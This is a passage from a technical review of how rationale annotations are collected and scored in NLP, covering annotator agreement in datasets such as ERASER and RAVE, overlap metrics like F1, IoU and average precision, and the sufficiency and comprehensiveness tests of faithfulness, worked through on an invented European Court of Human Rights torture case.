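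These workers then followed one of seven sets of instructions. As in the study by Sullivan and colleagues, changing the wording of a vague request had no clear effect. But when Chiang and Lee told workers more precisely to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident of the reviewer's sentiment, the workers marked 21% of the words, compared with 29% to 38% under the vague requests. They also agreed with each other more than under any other instruction. Showing workers examples with long highlights raised the share of words marked to 45% without improving agreement. Most of the results on agreement did not hold for the common-sense questions, where workers agreed more to begin with.

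The choice of instructions can change which attribution method appears to match people best. Chiang and Lee compared each method's highest-scoring words with the human marks, using the same classifier and explanations each time. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text, had a kappa of 0.47 with the marks from the precise request, compared with 0.42 for a plain gradient method. With the marks that followed the long examples, Integrated Gradients fell to 0.34 and the plain method had 0.41.

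Readers of a benchmark therefore need to know how its marks were made, but Chiang and Lee found that this information is incomplete for ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues describe the workers who made the three sets of marks they commissioned, but not the exact instructions. For the other four datasets, the original papers give the instructions but few details about the workers.

Training annotators also raises agreement. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a dataset of hate speech in three languages, had three people mark words in each text. Agreement was 61% to 80% in the first rounds and rose after the annotators had extra guidance sessions and marked the data again. *VECHR* (2023) reports a similar gain for labels rather than rationales. Its annotators classified what made applicants in European Court of Human Rights cases vulnerable, and their agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.64 between two pilot rounds of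 20 cases. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the marks got better, since guidance can also teach people to share one person's preferences.

### Two lawyers, forty cases

Xu and colleagues' RAVE dataset is the most detailed study of disagreement over this court's cases. Its two annotators were specialists in human rights law. One had worked at the Court as a case lawyer, and the other was a visiting professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. They refined the guidelines with the researchers on ten pilot cases, then separately marked 40 more.

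The task differed from the one behind the 2021 gold rationales. The lawyers knew which articles the applicant had invoked, but not how the judges had ruled. For each article, they predicted whether the Court would find a violation and highlighted the words that made a violation more or less likely. The 40 cases produced 76 case-article pairs.

The guidelines left much to legal judgement. For example, if domestic courts extend someone's detention several times for the same reasons, the lawyers should mark only one extension when that is enough to make the legal point, but all of them when the repetition itself could decide the case. Two careful lawyers who disagree about whether the repetition matters legally will mark the same case very differently under the same rule.

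Agreement was weak, with a mean kappa of 0.24 over the 76 pairs and a range from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 pairs were above 0.4. The first lawyer highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the second 373, out of about 2,760 words in a typical case. The first found nothing relevant in six of the pairs, and the second left three of those six unmarked.

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible causes into two groups. The first group concerns the material and the task:

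- The law may be open to more than one reading. The Convention's drafters chose fairly abstract wording so that it could apply to many situations.
- The account of the facts may be unclear or repetitive, because different court staff write in different styles.
- The annotators may lack information they need, for instance about which part of an article the applicant relies on.

The second group concerns the people, who may make careless mistakes or struggle with the software, though the researchers saw little sign of either. Their training and personal views may lead them to read a case differently. They may also change their minds over time, and the courts may too.

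The researchers then looked for measurable signs of these causes and tested whether each went with lower agreement. The clearest result involved complaints that were missing from HUDOC's metadata and that the researchers had restored by hand. Most of these were secondary complaints. Mean kappa was 0.09 for the restored complaints and 0.28 for the rest. The lawyers said they needed to know whether a complaint was main or secondary, which the task didn't include.

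Agreement was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, at 0.15 compared with 0.26 for other articles. That right has many parts, and a complaint about slow proceedings depends on different facts from one about a biased judge. A lawyer who knows only that the applicant invoked Article 6 has to guess which part is at issue. Agreement also tended to be lower when the fact section was longer, but the correlation was modest (−0.27).

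Unexpectedly, the lawyers agreed more on cases where the judges had split (0.34) than on cases where they had not (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on those questions had settled by the time the lawyers read the cases, which is possible but untested. Agreement did not clearly depend on whether the Court had listed a case as especially significant or whether both lawyers were equally familiar with it.

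The last result is hard to interpret because the description of the test is contradictory. Xu and colleagues write that 1 marks pairs where the lawyers predicted the same outcome, and the pairs marked 1 had a higher kappa (0.341 compared with 0.225). But they call this surprising and explain how lawyers might choose the same facts and still predict different outcomes. That explanation makes sense only if 1 marks different predictions. The averages also suggest this. The overall mean is 0.24, so only about one pair in eight can be in the group with the higher kappa, and two specialists are unlikely to have predicted the same outcome so rarely.

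These tests are suggestive at best. The 76 pairs come from only two people and 40 cases, so they aren't independent. With seven tests, only the results for missing complaints and split votes would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the result for missing complaints is strong, and it fits what the lawyers said they found difficult.

### How the unit affects kappa

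A mean kappa of 0.24 is far below ERASER's 0.62 to 0.85, but part of the gap may come from the unit of marking. Suppose two lawyers agree completely that paragraphs 3, 4 and 7 of the torture case matter. One highlights all three paragraphs in full, or 48 of the document's 156 words. The other highlights only "punched and kicked him", "handcuffed to a radiator" and "two broken ribs", or 11 words.

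Their kappa is 1 when counted by paragraph but 0.29 when counted by word, which is close to the average in RAVE. Xu and colleagues ignored marks on very common words such as "the" and "to", which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

A paragraph-level kappa shows whether the lawyers pick out the same events, while a word-level kappa also reflects how much of each description they highlight. Xu and colleagues chose the word level because they thought the paragraph level might make models look closer to experts than they are. Their concern is fair, because two lawyers who mark the same paragraph for different details would count as agreeing fully.

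*LiTEx* (2025) offers some evidence on how much of the disagreement comes from highlighting habits. Two annotators received 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with a written explanation of its label, and highlighted the words that the explanation relied on. Intersection over union (the number of words both people marked divided by the number that either marked) was 0.89 between the two annotators, but only 0.66 and 0.71 between each of them and the original e-SNLI highlights. People can therefore be quite consistent once they know which reason to look for, though they may not reproduce someone else's highlights. These texts average 16 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would agree on a judgment with 40 paragraphs of facts.

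A second lawyer would probably agree with the gold paragraphs in the 2021 court dataset more than RAVE's word-level figure suggests, but how much more is unknown.

### Noise or information

Researchers usually settle disagreement by majority vote and treat the minority's marks as errors. This works well for careless mistakes, because a worker who marks random words will rarely be in the majority. But it also discards sound reasons that only a minority noticed. If paragraph 5 of the torture case matters because a judge failed to ask about injuries, it matters even if only one lawyer in three notices.

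Disagreement can also follow a pattern. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which demographic groups differed systematically in the words they marked. A majority vote would mainly reflect whichever group had more annotators. They also report that the legal experts who annotated the Indian Supreme Court dataset differed in style, with some reasoning holistically and others marking the bare minimum. Averaging their rationales would produce one that matches neither style.

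A better approach is to find out why people disagree. For example, *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses VariErrNLI, a dataset in which four people labelled about 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. All four then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. An unusual explanation that others accept is a genuine alternative, while one that even its author rejects is probably a mistake.

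*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, applied a similar check to category choices. Depending on the question, the annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as matching, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and each side accepted the other's reading as valid.

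Neither dataset tests marked passages in long documents, but the method would suit such documents. Namazov and colleagues used a similar method on ten cases from the European court. One expert, who knew the article and the result but not the Court's reasoning, marked the facts that supported a violation. A second expert then saw only the marked text and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. This avoids penalizing a rationale for differing from someone else's, but the result depends on how strict the second expert is.

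To keep the disagreement, researchers can store a weight for each word or paragraph instead of a yes or no. In the torture case, paragraphs 3, 4 and 7 would get a weight of 1, and paragraphs 5 and 8 a weight of 0.5. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training on such graded marks with training on majority marks, using two hate speech datasets. One has English posts with three annotators each and an alpha of 0.49 for rationales. The other has Portuguese comments with two expert annotators and an alpha of 0.62.

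Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded marks generally work better, but their results are mixed. With one of their two training methods, the best model trained on graded marks had an F1 of 0.68 for overlap with the words most annotators marked in the English data, compared with 0.65 for majority marks. In the Portuguese data, majority marks did better, with 0.75 compared with 0.66 for graded marks. Graded marks may be more useful when annotators disagree more, but two datasets and one training run per setting are too few to be sure.

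RAVE's strongest result suggests that the two lawyers sometimes answered different questions because the task didn't specify the complaint precisely enough. Their disagreement seems to be neither careless error nor a valuable range of opinion, so averaging their marks or storing both wouldn't fix the problem. It would be better to tell annotators which part of the article is at issue and whether the complaint is the main one, and then measure how much disagreement is left.

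### Newer datasets and machine-made marks

Collecting several expert opinions per document is expensive, and recent datasets still compromise on it. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a hate speech dataset with marked moral rationales, measured agreement only for its Portuguese texts; each of the other languages had only one annotator. In the Portuguese texts, intersection over union for the rationales was between 0.55 and 0.63, while agreement on the moral categories was substantial or better. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary and Sharma, 2026) contains 7,450 explanations for 1,623 Indian legal documents that experts had annotated with the relevant statutes. This is far more than RAVE's 40 cases, but a large number of explanations cannot replace having two experts independently explain the same decision.

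*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators at marking spans of text in three tasks: finding errors in text generated from data, finding translation errors and detecting propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, but made errors about as often as skilled crowd workers, at a fraction of the cost.

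*Learning to Explain* (2026) goes further and uses model-made marks as the rationales for two collections of short texts. Two people checked a sample, with an alpha of 0.84 for 195 film-review sentences and 0.64 for 51 sentences from a test of grammar. The 0.84 can't be fairly compared with the 0.3 that Sullivan and colleagues found for film reviews, because single sentences leave less room for disagreement than whole reviews. The two people were also checking existing marks, and it is easier to accept a reasonable highlight than to choose the same one independently.

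Machine-made marks are an even riskier standard for judging other language models. Models trained on similar text may select the same passages for the same bad reasons, such as treating any mention of a hospital as evidence of ill-treatment. A high agreement score would then show only that the models share a flaw in how they select passages.

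## Scoring a selection against human marks

After the human marks are settled, researchers still have to decide how to score the overlap between the human and model selections. In the invented torture case, the lawyer marked paragraphs 3, 4 and 7, and the model selected 3, 7, 8 and 9. The model's selection can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the rule.

### Precision, recall and F1

Two of the model's four paragraphs are among the lawyer's, so its precision is 0.50. It found two of the lawyer's three, so its recall is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which reduces to a simple count:

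F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × shared paragraphs / (paragraphs selected + paragraphs marked)

The model's F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. F1 stays the same if the lawyer's and model's selections are swapped, so it can't show whether a model selects too much or too little. An irrelevant paragraph wastes a few seconds of a lawyer's time, but a missing one may contain the best evidence, so precision and recall are worth reporting too.

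The score also depends on whether the human marks are treated as one rationale or several. Suppose the lawyer had recorded two separate rationales, either of which would justify the label: paragraphs 3 and 7 together, or paragraph 4 alone. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) compares a model's selection only with the human rationale it most resembles. This raises the model's F1 to 0.67, because it no longer loses points for missing paragraph 4. The rule is fairer to a model that selects only one sufficient rationale, but it requires annotators to record which paragraphs belong together, and the 2021 court dataset has only one undivided list per case.

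### Counting words instead of paragraphs

Token F1 applies the same formula to words. The lawyer's three paragraphs contain 48 words and the model's four contain 73, with 32 in common, so token F1 is 0.53. This is slightly below the paragraph score because the model's two wrong paragraphs are a little longer than its two right ones.

The gap between token F1 and paragraph F1 can be much larger. If paragraph 8 quoted the district court at length and ran to 200 words instead of 21, the model's token precision would drop to 0.13 and its token F1 to 0.21. If instead the doctor's report in paragraph 7 were 200 words long, token F1 would be 0.88. The model makes the same four choices in each case, so its paragraph F1 stays at 0.57. A model that can only select whole paragraphs can't trim a long one, so its token F1 depends partly on how the court's staff divided the text.

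Glockner and colleagues count sentences for this reason. Under this scoring, a model by DeYoung and colleagues that selects one sentence from a film review had an F1 of 71.7%, compared with a token F1 of 14.5% under the original ERASER scoring. Counting sentences instead of tokens explains only part of this difference. Glockner and colleagues also compared the sentence with only the most similar highlight, but a review has around ten, and one sentence can't cover many of them.

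Token F1 makes more sense when both the person and the model can mark any run of words. A model that selects "broken ribs" where a lawyer marked "two broken ribs" then rightly gets most of the credit.

### Intersection over union

The model and the lawyer chose five different paragraphs between them and agreed on two, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 2/5, or 0.40. For a single document, IoU gives no information beyond F1, because each can be calculated from the other: F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

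DeYoung and colleagues use IoU differently, to test whether two spans match. They considered exact matching too harsh, since one extra word prevents a match but rarely changes the meaning. Under their rule, borrowed from computer vision, a span selected by the model counts as matched if its IoU with some human span is above 0.5. They then calculate an F1 score, called IOU F1, from the number of matches.

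This rule works poorly for paragraphs. If each paragraph is its own span, IoU is always 1 or 0, and IOU F1 equals the paragraph F1 of 0.57. But a program may merge neighbouring paragraphs into one span, as it would neighbouring words. The lawyer's spans are then 3–4 and 7, and the model's are 3 and 7–9. Measured in words, the IoU is 14/30, or 0.47, between paragraph 3 and the lawyer's first span, and 18/59, or 0.31, between paragraphs 7–9 and the second. Neither exceeds 0.5, so the model scores 0.

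When models select words, the one with the higher token F1 can have a much lower IOU F1. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on film reviews, once with human rationales and once without. The version trained without human rationales had a higher token F1 (0.322 compared with 0.285) but a far lower IOU F1 (0.012 compared with 0.124), probably because it selected many relevant words scattered through the reviews.

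The threshold also discards a lot of information. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, apply it to the entire selection, so their IOU F1 is the share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5. An IoU of 0.5 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.67, so a text with an F1 of 0.66 scores zero. They found that most overlaps were below the threshold. On one English task, judging whether two questions mean the same, two models had similar token F1 scores of 54.1% and 52.7%, but their IOU F1 scores were 17.3% and 35.9% respectively. Wang and colleagues conclude that IOU F1 is too coarse for word-level rationales. Their version also differs from that of DeYoung and colleagues, so IOU F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

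### Scores for ranked paragraphs

All of these scores depend on how much the model selects. Suppose it ranks all ten paragraphs by confidence, starting with 3, 8, 7, 9 and 4. Its F1 then depends on where it stops:

| Paragraphs selected | F1 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 3, 8 | 0.40 |
| 3, 8, 7 | 0.67 |
| 3, 8, 7, 9 | 0.57 |
| 3, 8, 7, 9, 4 | 0.75 |

Two models with identical rankings could therefore have very different F1 scores. Chalkidis and colleagues call F1 "less fair" because the methods they compared selected different shares of a case. They prefer R-precision, the precision among the model's top k paragraphs, where k is the number that the person marked. The lawyer marked three paragraphs, including two of the model's top three (3, 8 and 7), so the model's R-precision is 0.67. Precision, recall and F1 are equal here because the model and the person each select k paragraphs. The average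 R-precision over all cases is called mean R-precision, or mRP.

R-precision is a good way to compare rankings, but it doesn't measure how much text the model would show a user. A model that selected all ten paragraphs would still have an R-precision of 0.67 if its top three were 3, 8 and 7. The value of k also comes from the human answer, which isn't available for a new case. A lawyer using the model would have to read everything it selected, including paragraph 9. Papers should therefore report mRP with the average share of paragraphs selected, as Chalkidis and colleagues do.

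Wang and colleagues set k from the average share of text that people marked across the dataset, and select that share of every document regardless of what people marked in it. If the average is 31%, the model selects three paragraphs from a ten-paragraph document. This is closer to real use, but it assumes that a case with one relevant paragraph needs the same share selected as a case with ten.

Average precision avoids choosing a cut-off by combining all of them. It is the usual way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the selection grows. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, gives the formula as a sum over cut-offs, where P is precision and R is recall:

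AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Recall rises only when the next paragraph is one that the lawyer marked, so only those steps count. In the ranking above, that happens at three positions:

1. Paragraph 3 is first, where precision is 1/1.
2. Paragraph 7 is third, where precision is 2/3.
3. Paragraph 4 is fifth, where precision is 3/5.

Each step raises recall by a third, so average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.76. If paragraph 4 were ranked last instead of fifth, average precision would be 0.66.

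Average precision suits attribution methods, which give every word a number but don't set a cutoff for the rationale. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses it for these graded outputs, token F1 for yes-or-no masks and IOU F1 for longer spans. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, includes the same types of score, so ERASER's choices are still standard. Average precision is less informative for a model that passes only its selected paragraphs to the predictor, because the ranking of the rejected paragraphs changes the score but can't affect the predicted label.

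A model can also rank words well but select them poorly, so reporting only one kind of score can mislead. Muscato and colleagues trained one model on the words that most annotators had marked in English hate speech, and another on the words that any annotator had marked. The first model ranked words better, with an AUPRC of 0.745 against 0.239, but the second selected them better, with an IOU F1 of 0.495 against 0.141.

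### What to compare a score with

An F1 of 0.57 sounds mediocre, but it is impossible to judge without knowing what a trivial method would score and how well another person would do. For the torture case, measured against the first lawyer's marks, the comparison looks like this:

| Selection | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random paragraphs (average) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| All ten paragraphs | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
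| The model | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| The second lawyer | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

#### Random selection

A random ranking has an expected R-precision equal to the share of paragraphs that the person marked, which is 0.30 here. Over a dataset, its expected mRP is therefore the average share marked, or average sparsity. Chalkidis and colleagues report that random selection has an mRP of 30.7% on the full test set, where silver rationales contain 31% of the paragraphs, and 35.1% on the 50 gold cases, where the lawyer marked 36%.

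The chance level of average precision is harder to guess because it also depends on the number of paragraphs in the document. A random ranking of ten paragraphs with three marked has an average precision of 0.45 on average. With 100 paragraphs and 30 marked, the figure is only 0.33. A score of 0.45 is therefore well above chance on the long document but no better than chance on the short one.

The same problem appears across ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random scores and measured an AUPRC of 0.014 on the medical articles but 0.594 on the short common-sense questions. On those questions, a gradient method (0.585) and LIME (0.544) both matched the human marks slightly worse than chance. On the medical articles, a method based on attention (the weights a network learns to put on each word) scored lower, at 0.506, but this was 36 times the chance level.

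#### Selecting everything

If a person marked a share s of the paragraphs, selecting the entire document has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s / (1 + s). In the torture case, s is 0.30 and this baseline has an F1 of 0.46, even though it requires no judgement. That is better than a random selection of four paragraphs and not far below the model.

The formula works for a single document, but can overestimate a dataset's average score when applied to its average sparsity. If the lawyer marked 5% of the paragraphs in one case and 55% in another, the average sparsity is 30%, for which the formula gives 0.46. But selecting every paragraph scores 0.10 on the first case and 0.71 on the second, an average of 0.40. Variation in sparsity between documents always lowers the average score, which can be anywhere between 0.30 and 0.46 when the average sparsity is 30%.

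In Chalkidis and colleagues' development results, for example, the model selected about 90% of the paragraphs on average when they removed the penalty for long selections. The silver rationales for those cases contained 30% of the paragraphs, so F1 should be near 0.46 by the formula, but the actual F1 was 0.32. Variation in sparsity may explain much of the gap, although the amount the model selected also differed widely between training runs.

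The paper doesn't report the F1 for selecting every paragraph, though anyone with the data could calculate it in minutes. With an average sparsity of 36% on the gold cases, it must be between 0.36 and 0.53, a range that includes the best model's F1 of 0.48. We therefore can't tell from the published F1 scores alone whether the model did better than a program that returns the entire case. The comparison of mRP with random ranking is clearer evidence that the model learned something.

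#### Another person

The second lawyer marked paragraphs 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, so her F1 against the first lawyer is 0.75. A model with an F1 of 0.75 would agree with the first lawyer as well as she does. Researchers often call this figure the human ceiling, and it is a fairer target for a model than a perfect score of 1.

The ceiling varies a lot between datasets. In ERASER, human F1 ranges from 0.62 for questions about Wikipedia articles to 0.87 for FEVER, although these figures have the same weaknesses as the kappa scores from the same annotators. In the original *FEVER* paper, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) compared the regular annotators with experts who had no time limit and searched all of Wikipedia for evidence. The regular annotators had a precision of 95% but a recall of 72%. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual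 films.

A model can also score higher than human annotators do when compared with each other. *MultiVerS* (2021), a study of checking scientific claims, used 151 pairs of claims and evidence that two annotators had marked independently, and scored the second annotator's marks as if they were a model's output. Existing models matched the first annotator's choice of sentences better than the second annotator did, but not the first annotator's judgement of whether an article supported the claim. A model trained on thousands of marked examples can learn the annotators' habits, including arbitrary ones, whereas a second annotator relies on her own judgement, so the higher score doesn't mean the models were better at finding evidence.

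The choice of reference can affect the score as much as the choice of model. If the second lawyer's marks are the reference, the model's F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.67, because she considered paragraph 8 relevant. Some of these differences cancel out across many cases, but the effect of one lawyer consistently marking more broadly than the other does not. The gold cases in the 2021 dataset have only one annotator, so no human ceiling can be calculated for them.

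### Requiring the right label as well

None of these scores depends on the predicted label. A model could select exactly the lawyer's three paragraphs, wrongly predict a complaint about property, and still get a perfect F1. Joint scores give credit only when both the label and the evidence are right.

FEVER made this type of score popular. Systems tested on it have to search Wikipedia and decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the information there. Thorne and colleagues count a verdict of supported or refuted as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of evidence. For example, the claim that the 1992 Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one sentence that gives the location of the riots and another that gives the county's population rank. A system that finds only one of them gets no credit.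 Their own system chose the right verdict for 50.9% of the claims, but for only 31.9% when the evidence requirement was applied.

The FEVER score does not penalize extra evidence. In a 2018 competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the second-place team had an evidence precision of 22% and a recall of 83%, while the fourth-place team had a precision of 92% and a recall of 50%. The second-place system returned mostly irrelevant sentences, but it found a complete set of evidence more often. The score also requires no evidence for claims that are impossible to judge, so a system that gave that verdict every time would have scored 33.3%, higher than nine of the 24 entries in the results table.

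Verdict accuracy can also hide poor evidence selection. *GEAR* (2019), a system for the FEVER task, keeps only sentences whose relevance score is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0, most of the evidence it kept was irrelevant. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increased evidence precision from 24% to 71% and evidence F1 from 38% to 76%, but verdict accuracy stayed at about 75%.

Leaving precision out makes sense because the human marks are incomplete. After the competition, volunteers checked evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims and found 308 valid sets that the original annotators had missed. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables, leaves precision out of its score to avoid penalizing systems for returning valid evidence that annotators missed. It prevents systems from returning everything by allowing at most five sentences and 25 table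 cells.

A fixed limit would be hard to set for court cases because their length varies widely. Requiring a complete set would also be too strict. In a case with 25 paragraphs of facts, a typical gold rationale has around nine, and a model that found eight of the nine would score the same as one that found none.

*Fact or Fiction* (2020), which introduced the SciFact dataset of scientific claims, reports a strict score and a graded one. The strict score works like FEVER's, with a limit of three sentences per article. The graded score is an F1 over individual sentences, where a selected sentence counts as correct only if it belongs to a human rationale and comes with the right verdict. Extra sentences lower the graded score, so it needs no limit. *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (2021) reports that systems ranked similarly on both scores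 in a later competition on the same data. The graded score would suit paragraphs better because it gives partial credit.

Glockner and colleagues use two joint scores, both of which require the right label. The strict score also requires every sentence of a human rationale, while the lenient one requires only one sentence in common with it. On MultiRC, the reading comprehension dataset in ERASER, their best model by the strict score answered 67.7% of the items correctly. It met the strict standard on only 7.1% of the items and the lenient one on 55.7%. The strict score is low partly because the model could select no more than two sentences, while more than a quarter of the training items require three or more.

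In the torture case, the model fails the strict test because it missed paragraph 4. It would pass if the lawyer had recorded paragraphs 3 and 7 as a sufficient rationale on their own. It passes the lenient test either way, but so would most random selections of four paragraphs with the right label.

### One selection for several labels

In a multi-label task, researchers also have to decide whether to score one rationale per document or one per label. Suppose the applicant in the torture case also complained that his trial was unfair, and the lawyer marked paragraph 8 for that complaint. If researchers score one rationale per document, the reference becomes paragraphs 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the model's selection of 3, 7, 8 and 9 has an F1 of 0.75.

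Document-level F1 stays the same even if the model connects the paragraphs to the wrong complaints. One model might use paragraphs 3, 7 and 9 for torture and paragraph 8 for the unfair trial. Another might use paragraphs 8 and 9 for torture, and paragraphs 3 and 7, on the beating and the broken ribs, for the unfair trial. Both score 0.75, though the second model has no correct paragraph for either complaint.

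Counting pairs of a paragraph and an article solves this, much as SciFact's graded score counts pairs of a sentence and a verdict. The lawyer's marks make four pairs, with paragraphs 3, 4 and 7 matched to the article on torture and paragraph 8 to the article on unfair trial. The first model also has four pairs, three of them correct, so its F1 is still 0.75. The second model has no correct pairs and scores 0. If a model predicts an article that the applicant never invoked, every paragraph it selects for that article counts as an error.

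This only works if the model and the annotators both produce a rationale for each label. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* describes a model that does and tests it on summaries of papers about invasive species. Each paper addresses one or more of ten hypotheses, and annotators marked the evidence for them in 750 papers. A model that returns a single selection, like that of Chalkidis and colleagues, would score badly on such a test however good the selection was. Applying its four paragraphs to both complaints gives eight pairs, only three of them correct, for an F1 of 0.50.

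The 2021 court dataset has a single list of paragraphs per case, so researchers can score selections only at the document level. RAVE has separate marks for each article, so they could use it to score each case-article pair, but they would first have to decide how many highlighted words make a paragraph relevant.

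## Testing whether the selected text drives the prediction

Researchers test whether a model relied on the paragraphs it selected by changing the document and running the classifier again, since agreement with a lawyer's marks doesn't show this. If paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9 led the model to predict a torture complaint, its confidence in that prediction should drop when they are removed and stay about the same when they are the only input.

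### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two scores. Both start from the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label:

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the rationale alone

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability on the complement

The complement is the document without the selected paragraphs. Suppose the classifier gives the torture label a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.84 on the four selected paragraphs and 0.62 on the other six. Sufficiency is then 0.06 and comprehensiveness is 0.28.

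Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the model loses little confidence when it is given only the rationale. For comprehensiveness, a high score is good. The selection in this example is almost enough on its own, but the model still gives the torture label a probability above 50% when it is given only the six other paragraphs, possibly because they include paragraph 4, about the handcuffing.

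Either score can be negative. If comprehensiveness is negative, the classifier became more confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed, so it is unlikely that the rationale drove the prediction. Negative sufficiency, where the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full document, is less worrying because irrelevant text in the rest of the document may have lowered its confidence.

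Both scores use the predicted label, whether or not it is correct. A model that wrongly predicts a complaint about property can therefore have a perfectly faithful rationale for that prediction.

DeYoung and colleagues report these scores only for attribution methods, which need a cut-off to turn their word scores into a rationale. One option they describe is to keep a fixed number of top-scoring words, equal to the average number people marked in that dataset.

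### Averaging over growing selections

DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that it doesn't depend on one cut-off. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The idea comes from image classification. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the original test ranks small squares of an image by importance, replaces them in that order with random pixels, and averages the drop in the classifier's score.

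In the torture case, the model ranked paragraphs 3, 8, 7, 9 and 4 highest. Suppose that removing them one after another has these effects:

| Paragraphs removed | Probability of torture label | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3, 8 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 3, 8, 7 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 3, 8, 7, 9 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 3, 8, 7, 9, 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The average of the six drops is 0.22, including the first row, where nothing is missing, as the formula requires. If each paragraph accounts for the same drop whatever the order, a method that ranked them 4, 7, 3, 8, 9 would score 0.38. The total drop would still be 0.55, but the score would be higher because the paragraphs that affect the classifier's output most come earlier.

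Researchers choose different steps, so averages from different papers are rarely comparable. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for instance, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. The original steps also suit words better than paragraphs, because 1% of a case with 25 paragraphs is only a quarter of a paragraph.

### Why the scores need a baseline

A drop of 0.28 is hard to interpret without knowing how far the probability could have fallen. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore also run the classifier on an empty document. Their "null difference" is the difference between the classifier's confidence on the full text and its confidence on the empty document.

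They reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, and treat negative differences as zero:

Suff = 1 − max(0, probability on full text − probability on rationale)

Comp = max(0, probability on full text − probability on complement)

They then rescale both scores, where Suff₀ is the sufficiency of an empty rationale:

normalized sufficiency = (Suff − Suff₀) / (1 − Suff₀)

normalized comprehensiveness = Comp / null difference

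Suppose the classifier gives the torture label a probability of 0.30 on an empty document:

1. The null difference is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.
2. Suff is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for the four paragraphs and 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 for an empty rationale.
3. Normalized sufficiency is (0.94 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90.
4. Normalized comprehensiveness is 0.28 / 0.60 = 0.47.

The four paragraphs alone thus provide 90% of the confidence that the full text adds, and removing them takes away 47% of it.

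Carton and colleagues show why this matters using a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. Most harmless comments have no highlights. Their classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale looks perfectly sufficient. After normalization, the rationales for harmless comments are barely more informative than no text.

The same could happen in the torture case. If the classifier gave the torture label 0.85 on an empty document, the original sufficiency score would still look good at 0.06. Normalized sufficiency would be 0, because the classifier is slightly less confident with the four paragraphs than with none. Normalized comprehensiveness would be misleading, because the drop of 0.28 is more than five times the null difference of 0.05 and the formula caps the result at 1, a perfect score. Normalized scores are unreliable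 when the null difference is very small.

### Human rationales on the same tests

Human rationales should do well on these tests if people mark the evidence that matters. Carton and colleagues checked this on six datasets with four types of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the simpler logistic regression or random forests. The rationales' comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5 before normalization. Both scores could also change noticeably during training after accuracy levelled off.

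Some low scores came from annotators' mistakes. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale included the release date but not the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005 on the scale where 1 is best. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator missed one, and comprehensiveness was 0.001. Other low scores came from the classifier's mistakes. One annotator correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the words that made two sentences contradictory, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the classifier hadn't learned that contrast.

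A classifier can also become less confident without becoming less accurate. On MultiRC, it was less confident with human rationales than with the full text (sufficiency 0.85), but its accuracy rose. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy fell.

Carton and colleagues then studied how the marked words work together. They deleted a growing random share of words from each rationale, which returned those words to the complement, and tracked both scores. Two patterns are particularly informative:

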